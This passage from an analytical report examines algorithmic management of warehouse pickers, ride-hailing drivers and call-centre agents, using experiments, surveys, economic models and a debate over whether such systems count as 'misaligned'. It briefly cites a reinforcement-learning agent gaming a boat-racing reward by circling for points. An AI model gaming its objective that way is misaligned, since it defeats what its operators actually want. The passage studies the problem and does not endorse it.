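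One AI manager followed rules about how fast a player progressed towards the pickaxe, and another was a decision tree trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos, so neither was a language model. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions.

| Manager | Rated beginner | Rated advanced | Average pay per round | Perceived fairness, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
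| Skilled human player | 23% | 46% | 29 cents | |
| Human with the rule-based AI's advice | 17% | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 1% | 18 cents | No difference |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 1% | 11 cents | Lower |

Average pay would have been about 28 cents if the managers had accepted the players' own ratings of their skill. The rule-based AI paid far less, yet players thought it was as fair as a human manager and stayed just as motivated. When a rating was worse than players expected, they thought human managers were less fair, but this reaction was weaker under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think that people see less disrespect in a decision that nobody intended, and they warn of "silent exploitation".

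The players' calm may also have a simpler cause. The rule-based AI put 88 percent of them in the middle category, and only 11 percent earned nothing from a round, half the share under human managers. Slightly disappointing many people may provoke less anger than humiliating a few. Players' tolerance had a limit, though, as the decision tree, which rated 47 percent as beginners, lowered both their sense of fairness and their motivation. Players also could not talk to each other, so they could not find out that others earned more for the same work. British Uber drivers, who can talk to each other, do complain about their pay.

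Players in this experiment accepted a bad deal within 40 minutes, which resembles Sen's worry that people with little stop asking for more. A high score on a fairness survey therefore can't show that the pay is fair, which is a problem for anyone who uses perceived fairness to judge an employer.

### What short experiments leave out

Experiments that use imagined jobs may exaggerate people's dislike of software managers because, as Dong and colleagues point out, people find the idea of an AI boss worse than the reality. Short tasks could understate it, since a slight loss of respect over a coffee-shop name hardly matters, but the same loss every day for years might. Apart from the field experiments, most of these studies lasted between a few minutes and an hour and a quarter, so they can't show whether people get used to a software manager or grow more resentful.

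The samples are also unusual. Many participants came from websites where people do small online tasks for money. Schlund and Zitek limited their online experiments to people with an approval rating of at least 95 percent, so everyone who took part already worked under a rating system and had done well in it. People who had fared badly under such a system were less likely to be in these samples.

The stakes were also much smaller than those in the cases. The caption writers could win up to $20 in bonuses and the Minecraft players up to $1.50, while an agent in a British call centre can lose part of her monthly pay and a driver can lose the job altogether. People may tolerate a careless judge when only a small bonus is at stake, but not when they need the money for rent.

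Perhaps the most important thing missing from these experiments is the chance to explain oneself to a human manager. Dong and colleagues switched off communication between managers and players to keep the comparison clean, and the coffee-shop manager offered no way to dispute a score. Amazon's pickers and deactivated drivers care a great deal about being able to explain themselves. An experiment closer to their situation would give people a plainly wrong score, let only half of them put their case to someone who could change it, and then ask everyone how much the company respected them.

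## What the cases share and where they differ

The experiments compared managers while holding the rest of the job constant. Real jobs also differ in how easily a worker can see a score, dispute it or leave the job over it, which affects how much harm a bad score does. The table compares Amazon's American warehouses, Uber, and call centres that score calls automatically.

| | Warehouse picker | Uber driver | Call-centre agent |
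|---|---|---|---|
| What the software measures | Items per hour, gaps between scans | Location, offers accepted, ratings, signs of fraud | Length and content of calls, sometimes mood or tone |
| Who sets the pace | The employer, through an hourly rate | The driver, under pressure from pay and bonuses | The queue of callers and the employer's targets |
| What a bad score leads to | Questions, warnings, eventually dismissal | A blocked account, sometimes without notice | Coaching, a smaller bonus, sometimes discipline |
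| Whether the worker can see it | The rate is on a screen, but the rules may not be clear | The rating is visible, but fraud flags and the pay formula are not | Often the score, seldom the reasons for it |
| Whether the worker can contest it | Yes, with a manager on site, who may refuse | Through an app or phone line, often without reaching anyone with authority | Through a manager, who may not understand the score |
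| How easily the worker can leave | Resigning ends the wage | The driver can log off at any time, which also ends the income | Resigning ends the wage |

In each job the software counts events that the work already produces, such as scans, trips or calls. This makes measurement easy, but the record omits what happens between those events. Searching for a missing item, taking a detour at a passenger's request or spending extra time with a bereaved caller can all look like poor work. Workers fare better when they can explain what happened to someone with the authority to change the record, as pickers usually can and deactivated drivers often cannot.

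Drivers have the most freedom to stop for the day and the least protection against losing the work altogether. Anderson counts the ability to leave as one of a worker's protections, but leaving helps less when other employers use similar software. A British agent who resigns because her employer records every call will probably find the same practice at the next call centre.

The picker and the driver also lose discretion in different ways. The picker loses control over the order and pace of the work, while the driver chooses when to work but cannot find out how the software sets the pay. A limit on hourly targets would help the picker but not the driver.

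### How common these systems are

Researchers study warehouses, ride-hailing and call centres because software manages people closely there, which makes them a poor guide to an ordinary office or shop. Large surveys cover more kinds of work, but their respondents differ. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, report the OECD's survey of managers. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey of firms, part of the EU's regular polling. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) analyses employees' answers, and Thorn Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard (2024), in *Computer in Command*, surveyed trade union members in the Nordic countries.

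| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | The firm provides at least one of 15 tools | 90% in the United States, 79% on average in four European countries, 40% in Japan |
| Eurobarometer | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU firms | The firm uses AI or algorithmic management | 42% |
| Eurofound | EU employees | A program monitors performance, allocates tasks or sets hours | 19%, 18% and 10% |
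| Nordic survey | Over 6,000 union members in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing | At least one form of algorithmic management | 76% |

The OECD's figures are high partly because its definition is broad, as its own brief notes. The definition includes software that only collects data on workers without processing them, so a firm that merely records working time electronically could count.

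Software that measures work is common, but Uber's automated suspensions are not typical of employers in general. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 69 percent of managers surveyed reported software that instructs workers and 67 percent reported software that monitors them, but only 35 percent reported software that evaluates them. American firms use all three types heavily, and more than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools. Across the six countries, 23 percent of managers reported tools that reward good performance and 14 percent reported tools that penalise poor performance.

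The most common use behind the Eurobarometer's 42 percent was customer service, so the figure may include firms whose only tool is a website chatbot, and it does not measure how many firms manage staff with software. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36 percent of the firms using these tools monitored performance with them, which would be about 15 percent of all the firms. The survey also found that 49 percent of firms do not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. The summary of Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, contrasts that distrust with the 42 percent who "already use it", but the two results are compatible because a firm can use a chatbot and still refuse to let software choose whom to promote.

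In the same survey, 90 percent of firms said that people make the decisions. Marta's employer could truthfully say the same, since a supervisor brings her the printout, although he can't change the figure on it. Asking firms who decides doesn't establish whether that person has any real choice.

Eurofound's figures come from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which was based on face-to-face interviews with more than 36,600 people in 35 countries. Eurofound's figures are much lower than the OECD's, but both could be right. If 79 of 100 equally large firms each monitored a quarter of their staff, the software would cover about 20 percent of employees. Employees may also fail to notice software that runs in the background, so Eurofound's 19 percent could be too low.

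Even surveys of workers give different estimates of how many people have an "algorithmic boss," so an estimate means little unless readers know what the survey asked. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, uses the same working-conditions survey to estimate that algorithmic management affects 42.3 percent of workers, ranging from 27 percent in Greece to 70 percent in Denmark. Eurofound's three shares add up to only 47 percent, so they could produce 42.3 percent only if hardly anyone reported more than one function. EPRS was probably counting more broadly. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that digital devices automatically allocate the working time of 24 percent of EU workers, more than twice Eurofound's figure for hours.

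Eurofound recorded the highest rates in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage. Clerical workers, technicians and machine operators reported the software most often. It was uncommon in education, agriculture and construction. The cases are therefore more relevant to a bank's back office than to a school, though the bank's software may do only part of what Amazon's does.

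### What managers and workers notice

In the OECD survey, 60 percent of managers said the software improved their decisions because it gave them more information, speed and autonomy. Managers also reported higher satisfaction with their own jobs. In the warehouse and call-centre studies, by contrast, some supervisors could do little except pass on a score. A mid-level manager may choose what the dashboard measures while the supervisor below has to act on it, so software could give one person more discretion by taking it from another.

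Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, at 28 percent, and 27 percent mentioned inadequate protection of workers' health. American managers reported the most concerns and also had the most tools.

Almost two-thirds of managers said their firms consulted workers or their representatives about the software, but a European review of health studies found that workers frequently feel excluded from decisions about introducing it. The samples differ, and managers and workers may also mean different things by consultation. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence, though a manager could still call that consultation.

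### Strain, exhaustion and health

In Eurofound's data, employees whose work software monitors, schedules or assigns reported higher demands, especially a heavier workload and more time pressure. They were also more likely to report job strain, which Eurofound defines as demands that exceed the resources for meeting them. Because those resources include autonomy and support, the definition is close to Karasek's. Performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and wellbeing.

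Eurofound also tested whether software makes an already strained job worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of employees with neither strain nor monitoring are exhausted, compared with 40 percent of those with strain alone and 25 percent of those with monitoring alone. If the effects simply added up, 45 percent of employees with both would be exhausted. A figure of 47 percent would mean that monitoring made the effect of strain slightly worse. Eurofound found a small extra effect of this kind for monitoring, with more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and lower engagement among strained employees than the separate effects would predict. Automated task allocation had no such effect, and automated scheduling seemed to ease the effects of strain slightly, though that result was only marginally significant.

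The same software can therefore have different effects depending on which part of a manager's job it does. In the experiments, too, software that judged people provoked more resentment than software that assigned work.

None of this establishes that monitoring caused the exhaustion. Employers can most easily monitor jobs whose output they can count, and many of those jobs were fast and repetitive before any software arrived. A firm that cares little about its staff may both monitor them and understaff their shifts. Other errors can make the difference between monitored and unmonitored employees look smaller than it is. Employees who don't know that software is monitoring them will be counted as unmonitored, and people who quit because of the monitoring may no longer be in a monitored job when the interviewer calls.

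Health researchers have reached similar conclusions from a wider set of studies. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in the *Scandinavian Journal of Work, Environment & Health*, summarises a 2025 review of 39 studies by European occupational safety institutes. The review found that the software often raises demands while reducing resources such as autonomy and contact with colleagues. Evidence of benefits was limited and largely theoretical. Thirty-three of the studies were peer-reviewed, but the review itself was not, and much of the quantitative evidence on time pressure came from platforms.

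The editorial also cites a survey of 27,250 EU workers in which each one-unit rise in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with 21 percent more psychosocial risks, such as time pressure, and 16.5 percent more health problems. It does not explain how large one unit is, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the link than of its size.

The Nordic survey bears more directly on two of the cases because it concentrated on sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing. According to the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, which published it, workers under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, a heavier workload, more stress and greater worry about their jobs. Bowdler and colleagues report that stress was nearly twice as high where employers used the software intensively as where they did not use it. They describe the sample as representative,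 but everyone in it belonged to a union and worked in a sector that uses the software heavily, so the 76 percent in the table can't be generalized to all Nordic workplaces. The stress is still notable because these countries have strong protections for workers.

Giving workers influence over decisions seems to reduce the harm. According to a summary by FES, a German political foundation, the Nordic study linked both transparency and employees' influence to less harm. Bowdler and colleagues judge that involving workers matters more than explaining the system to them. This is plausible, since workers who can negotiate may get an unreasonable target lowered, whereas those who only understand it still have to meet it. But employers who share decisions may also staff their shifts better and treat people more kindly in other ways, and a survey taken at one time can't separate those effects from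 the effect of influence. An OECD experiment on consultation in three German firms tests the idea more directly.

### Whether monitoring raises output

Employers usually justify monitoring by saying that it improves performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 independent samples in their meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, and found no gain in performance. They had predicted one, partly because an earlier meta-analysis had found one.

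| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the firm's resources | 0.09 |

These correlations are all small on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a firm monitors half its staff, and half of all its staff report high stress. A correlation of 0.11 would mean that 55.5 percent of monitored employees reported high stress, compared with 44.5 percent of the others. For performance, the two groups would differ by one percentage point.

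The other main meta-analysis of 2022 was *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by the psychologists Ravid, White and colleagues. In a working version, they found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

*The Invisible Eye?* (2014), by contrast, reports two field studies of how often, rather than whether, a firm monitored people. Employees who were assessed more frequently did better on measures of call quality, and the second study extended the work to two call centres. More frequent feedback may have helped them improve. They may also have learned what the assessment rewarded, or better-run teams may have assessed people more often.

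An average near zero can also hide gains in some places and losses in others. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a specific limit to meet. But their analysis suggests that targets and feedback worsen monitoring's effects on satisfaction and stress. Targets may therefore make monitoring both more productive and harder on workers. If so, an average across all kinds of monitoring is a poor guide to its effects in an Amazon warehouse, where every picker has a target.

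The pooled studies also differ from the cases in setting. In one laboratory experiment that Siegel and colleagues mention, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Field studies have concentrated on call centres. Effects were probably smaller in the laboratory than in the field, perhaps because years of monitoring do more harm than five minutes, or because the field studies picked up other differences between monitored and unmonitored jobs. Random assignment prevents that problem in laboratory experiments, but they can't reproduce the threat of losing a job.

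The recent experiments with AI judges give little support to the employers' case, since the caption writers' work got worse and the food-bank volunteers tried no harder. The clearest gains in output came from software that did something other than judge workers, such as distributing lists to Alibaba's pickers or suggesting replies to chat agents. Monitoring can still change how people work. When Amazon's managers stopped enforcing rates in 2020, workers' idle time went up. But some of those pauses may have prevented injuries, so reducing them doesn't necessarily benefit even the employer.

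### Software or the strategy behind it

A firm can demand 350 items an hour without an algorithm. Taylor timed workers with a stopwatch, and a foreman with a clipboard can dismiss the slowest picker. On this view, the software only carries out managers' decisions, and critics who blame it excuse the managers.

In these cases, employers made different choices about how to use similar technology. Amazon's American managers ask about gaps of three to five minutes, while its French idle-time indicator started at ten minutes. In Britain, Uber paid drivers a published rate for years before changing its policy. Some call centres use automatic scores only for coaching, and others tie them to bonuses.

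But some strategies are not affordable without software. Listening to a call takes a supervisor about as long as the call itself, so checking every call by hand would require roughly one listener per agent, which no firm would pay for. Software can score every call cheaply, which also gives a hostile manager a list of small mistakes to use against anyone. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that these systems can expand managers' powers well beyond what older forms of supervision could sustain. Bowdler and colleagues go further and call algorithmic management a new form of work organisation, though they also say that its effects depend on managers' choices. Both claims can be true, since the software gives managers more options and they still choose among them.

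If the firms kept their goals but replaced the software with people, most of the back injuries would probably remain, because a foreman can also enforce a dangerous hourly rate. So would the conflict between sounding patient and hurrying, which agents at BT blamed on their managers. Firms would still close accounts without a hearing, since Uber says a person made the mistake about Aiesha's licence. But they would find it much harder to keep up dynamic pay for every trip, and nobody would time a picker's every pause.

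People in the experiments felt less respected merely because they believed an algorithm managed them, and replacing the software with human managers would also remove that effect. But the effect was moderate, and in Schlund and Zitek's phone-sales experiment the purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether a person or an algorithm did it.

The surveys can't show how much of the harm the software causes, because firms that use it also have different strategies from firms that don't. A better study would follow workers before and after their employer introduced a system, and compare them with workers whose employer adopted the same targets without it. Bowdler and colleagues also call for studies that follow people over time. The closest example in the cases is Amazon's pause in discipline in 2020, when scanners kept logging gaps but managers stopped acting on slow rates, and injuries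 fell. This suggests the harm came more from what the company did with the record than from the record itself, though demand and staffing changed in the same months.

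## Should a system that meets its targets but degrades workers count as misaligned?

Amazon's scanners record gaps in workers' activity as the company intends, but some critics would still call such a system misaligned. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, where alignment means, roughly, that a system's behavior fits the goals or values it ought to serve. Whether a warehouse system is misaligned therefore depends on whose goals and values count.

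### Aligned with whom

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible standards for alignment. A system could follow a person's literal instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or moral values as an individual or a society defines them. Following literal instructions is risky. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, and it collected points by circling without finishing the race.

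Gabriel compares these standards mainly for one person using one AI system. Software that manages people involves at least two parties. The operator is the firm that deploys the system and sets its goals, and the affected parties are the workers, whom the system acts on but who don't set those goals. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that researchers have tended to focus on a single operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whether developers should also consider people other than the user.

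If a firm's software enforces a target of 300 items an hour, it is aligned with the firm's instructions. It is aligned with the firm's interests only if the target still benefits the firm after accounting for injury claims, resignations and mistakes. Whether it is aligned with the workers' interests depends on how the pace affects them. It may or may not also be aligned with values that most of society shares, such as safety and fair treatment.

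Workers' interests can't be the only standard. Gabriel points out that a person may benefit from stealing without being entitled to steal. Similarly, a picker might benefit from being paid for doing nothing, but software isn't misaligned just because it detects her absence. Any wider definition of misalignment needs a principle for weighing one party's claims against another's.

### How an objective leaves things out

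Software manages people using numbers that always capture only part of their work. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The Amazon worker who printed barcodes and scanned them from a single spot is an example, because a scan is good evidence that a worker walked to the shelf only until someone gains by scanning without walking.

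A target can also do damage even when the measure is accurate. A picker recorded at 350 items an hour may have handled them all, but the figure omits the effect on her back. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains why an employer can benefit from ignoring a good measure for this sort of reason.

In their model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks, and the burden on her depends on the total. The employer sees only signals of her effort, which may be accurate for one task and useless for another. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus tied to each signal. A bigger bonus for a measurable task draws her attention away from the tasks the employer can't measure.

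For example, suppose that the value of a call-centre agent's day to the firm equals her speed multiplied by her patience. On a fixed wage she puts 5 units of effort into each, which gives 25. A bonus for speed raises her total effort from 10 units to 11, but she puts 9 into speed and 2 into patience, so the value falls to 18.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. The best contract may be a flat wage, provided people will do some work without a bonus. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores had made a similar argument, warning that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Employers can also put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Amazon does something like this by setting rates for picking but not for training.

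In the model, the employer also benefits from the neglected task, which explains why a firm might regret a speed target. The model fits workers' health less well. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that piece rates can lead workers to mistreat shared equipment. An employer that owns the machines has a reason to protect them by weakening the piece rate, but it may have no such reason to protect its workers' health unless injuries cost it enough money.

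*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Nobody writes one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. The reward function, which defines good outcomes for an AI system, has gaps for similar reasons, so the paper treats misspecified objectives as routine.

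Their main example is a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom supply the missing term, and she knows she may lose money or her reputation if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. In a warehouse, a foreman told to reach 300 items an hour may know, without being told, that he shouldn't hurry a man with an injured shoulder. Software enforces the number unless somebody has written an exception.

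### A worked example

Suppose a picker works at pace r. Each shift, her work is worth £10r, and the strain and risk of injury cost her the equivalent of £r²/2. Harm rises with the square of the pace because each increase in speed hurts more than the last. She cannot physically go faster than 15.

| Pace | Value of output | Harm to the picker | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £50 | £12.50 | £37.50 |
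| 8 | £80 | £32 | £48 |
| 10 | £100 | £50 | £50 |
| 12 | £120 | £72 | £48 |
| 15 | £150 | £112.50 | £37.50 |

If the software's objective includes only output, it sets the worker's pace, r, at her limit of 15, because each extra unit of pace adds £10 of output. If the objective also includes the harm, the best pace is 10, because an extra unit of pace adds about £r of harm, which equals the £10 gain when r is 10. At a pace of 15 the firm gets three times as much output as at a pace of 5, but the value of output minus harm is the same.

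Output and net value rise together up to a pace of 10. A firm that had only run its warehouse at a pace between 5 and 8 would find output an excellent guide to net value, and would have no warning that it becomes unreliable at a higher pace.

The firm may bear part of the harm through sick pay, compensation and the cost of hiring replacements. If it bears half, its return is 10r − r²/4, which rises until a pace of 20, so it still chooses 15. It slows the work only if it bears more than two-thirds of the harm. A well-informed firm that pursues its real interests can therefore choose a pace that leaves it and the picker worse off in total than a slower pace would.

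The example assumes that a sore back can be valued in money. If the harm were only r²/4, the best pace for both parties together would be the physical limit. Amazon's own research teams disagreed about whether speed causes injuries at all, so the real harm curve is uncertain.

### The case for "misaligned"

The software in the example ends up at 15 for the same reason that the racing boat went in circles. Its objective omits something important, and the harder it optimises, the more damage it does. The mechanism is the same whether the omitted thing matters to the operator or only to the picker.

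Some of the technical literature already uses "misaligned" broadly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system misaligned when its reward function differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans", and they count people affected by its behaviour among those humans. They also treat bias in hiring software as an alignment problem, although the person wronged is the job applicant, who neither built the software nor chose to use it.

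Management software can also take away a supervisor's power to account for what the objective leaves out. Marta's supervisor believed her about the empty bin but couldn't change her figure. A stopwatch leaves out the same things, but the foreman holding it can decide not to write down the three minutes. Critics who call these systems misaligned are objecting to this loss of discretion as well as to the harsh target.

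One practical reason to call such a system misaligned is that "aligned" sounds like praise. If the word means only that software does what its operator wants, a firm could truthfully advertise its software as aligned even if it injures staff.

### The case against it

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) quotes a narrower definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Alignment in this sense is a relationship between a tool and its owner, and it doesn't imply that the owner's aims are good. Software that enforces a punishing work rate at the firm's request clearly counts as aligned under this definition.

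The fault then lies in power, law or contract. The firm in the example chooses 15 because it doesn't pay for most of the harm, and better engineering would only help it reach 15 sooner. To change that choice, somebody has to make the firm liable for injuries, cap the pace or give pickers enough power to refuse it. Calling the problem misalignment suggests that engineers should fix it, which could help executives avoid discussing their targets.

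Using "misaligned" this broadly also makes it less useful as a technical term for safety researchers, who need a word for systems that pursue goals nobody gave them and resist correction. Few would call a cigarette machine misaligned, though it harms people while working as designed. If the word also covers a lawful but harsh pick rate, it no longer indicates whether the operator is in control.

Many management systems are also too simple to be called misaligned. Korinek and Balwit apply the idea of an agent wherever it is useful to describe something as pursuing goals. That description may be useful for software that adjusts the pay for every trip, but hardly for a timer that sends an alert after ten minutes without a scan.

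Finally, people disagree about what workers deserve. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method short of dictatorship can always combine individuals' rankings into a consistent ranking for society while meeting a few modest conditions. If society has no complete set of preferences, a system can't be aligned with them.

### A separate term for harm to others

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to anybody else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals and take account of everyone it affects. Software that meets a firm's targets by degrading warehouse pickers is directly aligned but socially misaligned if the firm doesn't mind the harm. With these terms, safety researchers can still separate systems that fail to pursue their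 operators' goals from systems that pursue harmful ones, and the firm can no longer treat "aligned" as proof that its software is harmless.

Their account of social alignment also deals with much of the disagreement, because it needs only a partial ranking of outcomes. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C, and a system is socially misaligned only if it goes against a ranking on which people generally agree. Most people would probably agree that a firm shouldn't hide a known risk of injury from its pickers. They are more divided over personalised pay for drivers, so it is less clear that this counts as misalignment. Taking customers from a rival harms the rival, but it doesn't count as misalignment because most societies accept competition.

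The worry about simple software is easier to resolve if "misaligned" describes the whole deployment, including the targets, the penalties and the staff who act on the output. An idle-time alert is harmless if a technician uses it to find broken scanners, but it can be part of a socially misaligned deployment if a manager uses it to discipline people for going to the toilet.

The objection about power is still partly right, because a new term doesn't make anybody change a target. But Korinek and Balwit agree that social misalignment typically comes from conflicts between individual and group goals, and they look mainly to governance for solutions. Using their term therefore doesn't imply that engineers can solve the problem. In discussions of management software, "misaligned with the workers" or "socially misaligned" is clearer than "misaligned" on its own.

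### Unforeseen harm and accepted harm

The narrow and wide views differ most clearly when a firm learns about a harm. Korinek and Balwit describe Ted, who builds software to screen résumés and leaves out applicants' race because he wants to avoid bias. The software picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted didn't get what he wanted. Their example of a failure of social alignment is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing.

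In another version of Mark's story, the polarisation dismays him, and Korinek and Balwit treat this as a case where the objective was too narrow. The system and its effects are identical in both versions, and only his reaction differs. On the narrow view of alignment, a harmful system can therefore become aligned because its owner learns of the harm and does not mind.

Suppose Leila's bank discovers that its scoring software marks her down for her accent. Both views count this as misalignment, because the bank wanted accurate scores. If the bank then decides that a fix would cost too much and keeps using the scores for bonuses, Leila loses the same money, but only the wide view still counts the system as misaligned. The table shows the result under each of the four standards.

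| Aligned with | Harm the firm didn't foresee and would have avoided | Harm the firm knew of and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Aligned | Aligned |
| The operator's real interests | Misaligned | Aligned, unless the harm costs the firm more than it gains |
| The workers' interests | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Shared values | Misaligned if people broadly agree that the harm is wrong | Misaligned if people broadly agree that the harm is wrong |

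A defender of the narrow view could reply that the label should change because the problem has moved from engineering to ethics. This is a fair point about remedies, since a firm that didn't know about a harm may need only better measurement, while one that knew needs a reason to care. But the change is odd for anyone who uses "misaligned" to judge how a system treats people.

Amazon's case lies between the two columns. It kept its targets after Projects Soteria and Elderwand linked pace to injury, but a later internal analysis disputed the link. It is therefore safer to conclude that Amazon accepted a risk its researchers had measured than a harm it was sure of. On the wide view, this uncertainty affects how much to blame the company, but whether the system served its workers depends only on the pace's actual effect.

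Firms can also avoid finding out whether their systems harm workers. Korinek and Balwit note that operators may have too little incentive to look for harm, and suggest impact assessments like those governments require before a highway or airport is built. Not having foreseen a harm is a weak defence if a cheap check would have revealed it.

### Consent, higher pay and lower prices

An employer could answer that its workers agreed to the job and are paid for it. Korinek and Balwit's own definition gives this some support. They say an AI system imposes an externality, a cost or benefit to outsiders, when it affects people without their agreement and without compensation.

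Consent counts for more when people know what they are accepting. An Uber driver who sees an offer of £16.50 and takes it has agreed to that price, even if he doesn't know the passenger's fare. Some of Amazon's workers didn't know at first that the company was timing them. Agreeing to a job doesn't mean agreeing to every target that software later sets. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that workers can expect the law and custom to read reasonable duties into a contract and to exclude unreasonable ones, such as finishing a job after the employer has locked them out. A target that most people could meet only by hurting themselves seems closer to an unreasonable duty.

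Sen worried that people with few opportunities come to want less, and Gabriel repeats the point. This worry also applies to consent, but it can be overused. Someone who likes fast work and knowingly takes it for extra money is probably a better judge of that bargain than an outside critic.

Whether higher pay can justify a faster pace depends partly on whether the firm gains more than the worker loses. In the worked example, raising the pace from 10 to 15 brings the firm £50 but does the picker £62.50 of harm. A pay rise that made up for this harm would cost the firm more than it gained, so a firm that had to compensate her in full would choose 10. If the harm were r²/4, the faster pace would do her only £31.25 of additional harm, and a £40 pay rise could justify it by leaving both better off.

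Extra pay can't justify everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that people can't fully trade some things they value, including the right to fair treatment, and Kant's account of dignity leads to a similar conclusion. Extra money can make up for a tiring shift, but it is a poor substitute for a hearing when a platform has accused a driver of fraud.

Lower prices mostly change who benefits. If the firm gave all £150 of output to its customers, the net value at a pace of 15 would still be £37.50. If customers valued each unit of pace at £15 instead of the £10 the example assumes, the best pace would be 15. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe such a case, in which the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase, but few parcels are so urgent. Gabriel also describes rights as claims that resist being added up, so on that view many small savings for customers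 can't outweigh a serious injury to one picker.

### Language models and people who are not their users

Korinek and Balwit want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems, partly because some operators won't follow the norms that already apply to them. The makers of language models now publish similar rules, though the companies write the rules themselves. These documents distinguish people who may give the model instructions from people it only affects. Workers managed by software are usually in the second group.

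OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

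Co-op Legal Services uses an OpenAI model to score its agents' calls, so these values should apply there. Although the agents don't instruct the model, care would seem to require it to consider how a wrong "fail" might affect them, and honesty would require it to indicate when a garbled transcript makes the answer uncertain. Supporting their agency is harder, because a model that receives a transcript and returns pass or fail has no contact with them. The employer would have to give them the reasons for a score and a way to reply.

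OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. A harder example would be an employer asking for a lawful rota that the model can predict will exhaust the staff.

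Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three "principals" whose wishes its Claude models should weigh: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on the models, and end users. A picker scored by a Claude-based system would not be a principal unless she also used it, so her protection would come from the document's broader ethics. The document generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and by good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom. This could help in cases that no rule anticipates, but a worker can cite good judgment less easily in a dispute than a fixed limit. Anthropic adds on its website that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

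These rules don't cover most of the software in the warehouse and ride-hailing cases. Scanner logs, idle-time alerts and pay formulas don't need a language model. A company could also give a model a task so narrow, such as checking whether an agent read out a disclaimer, that it would have little chance to notice the harm.

Research on AI managers and workers' agency still describes the problem better than it tests solutions. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, a conceptual paper without new data, argues that scores miss contributions such as mentoring, informal leadership and creativity. For example, an output score would miss that the slogan writers gave colleagues less advice under an algorithmic manager, because their own output didn't fall. Konjen proposes using language models to include peer feedback, team climate and the quality of communication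 in evaluations, and giving employees the right to challenge the data and put it in context.

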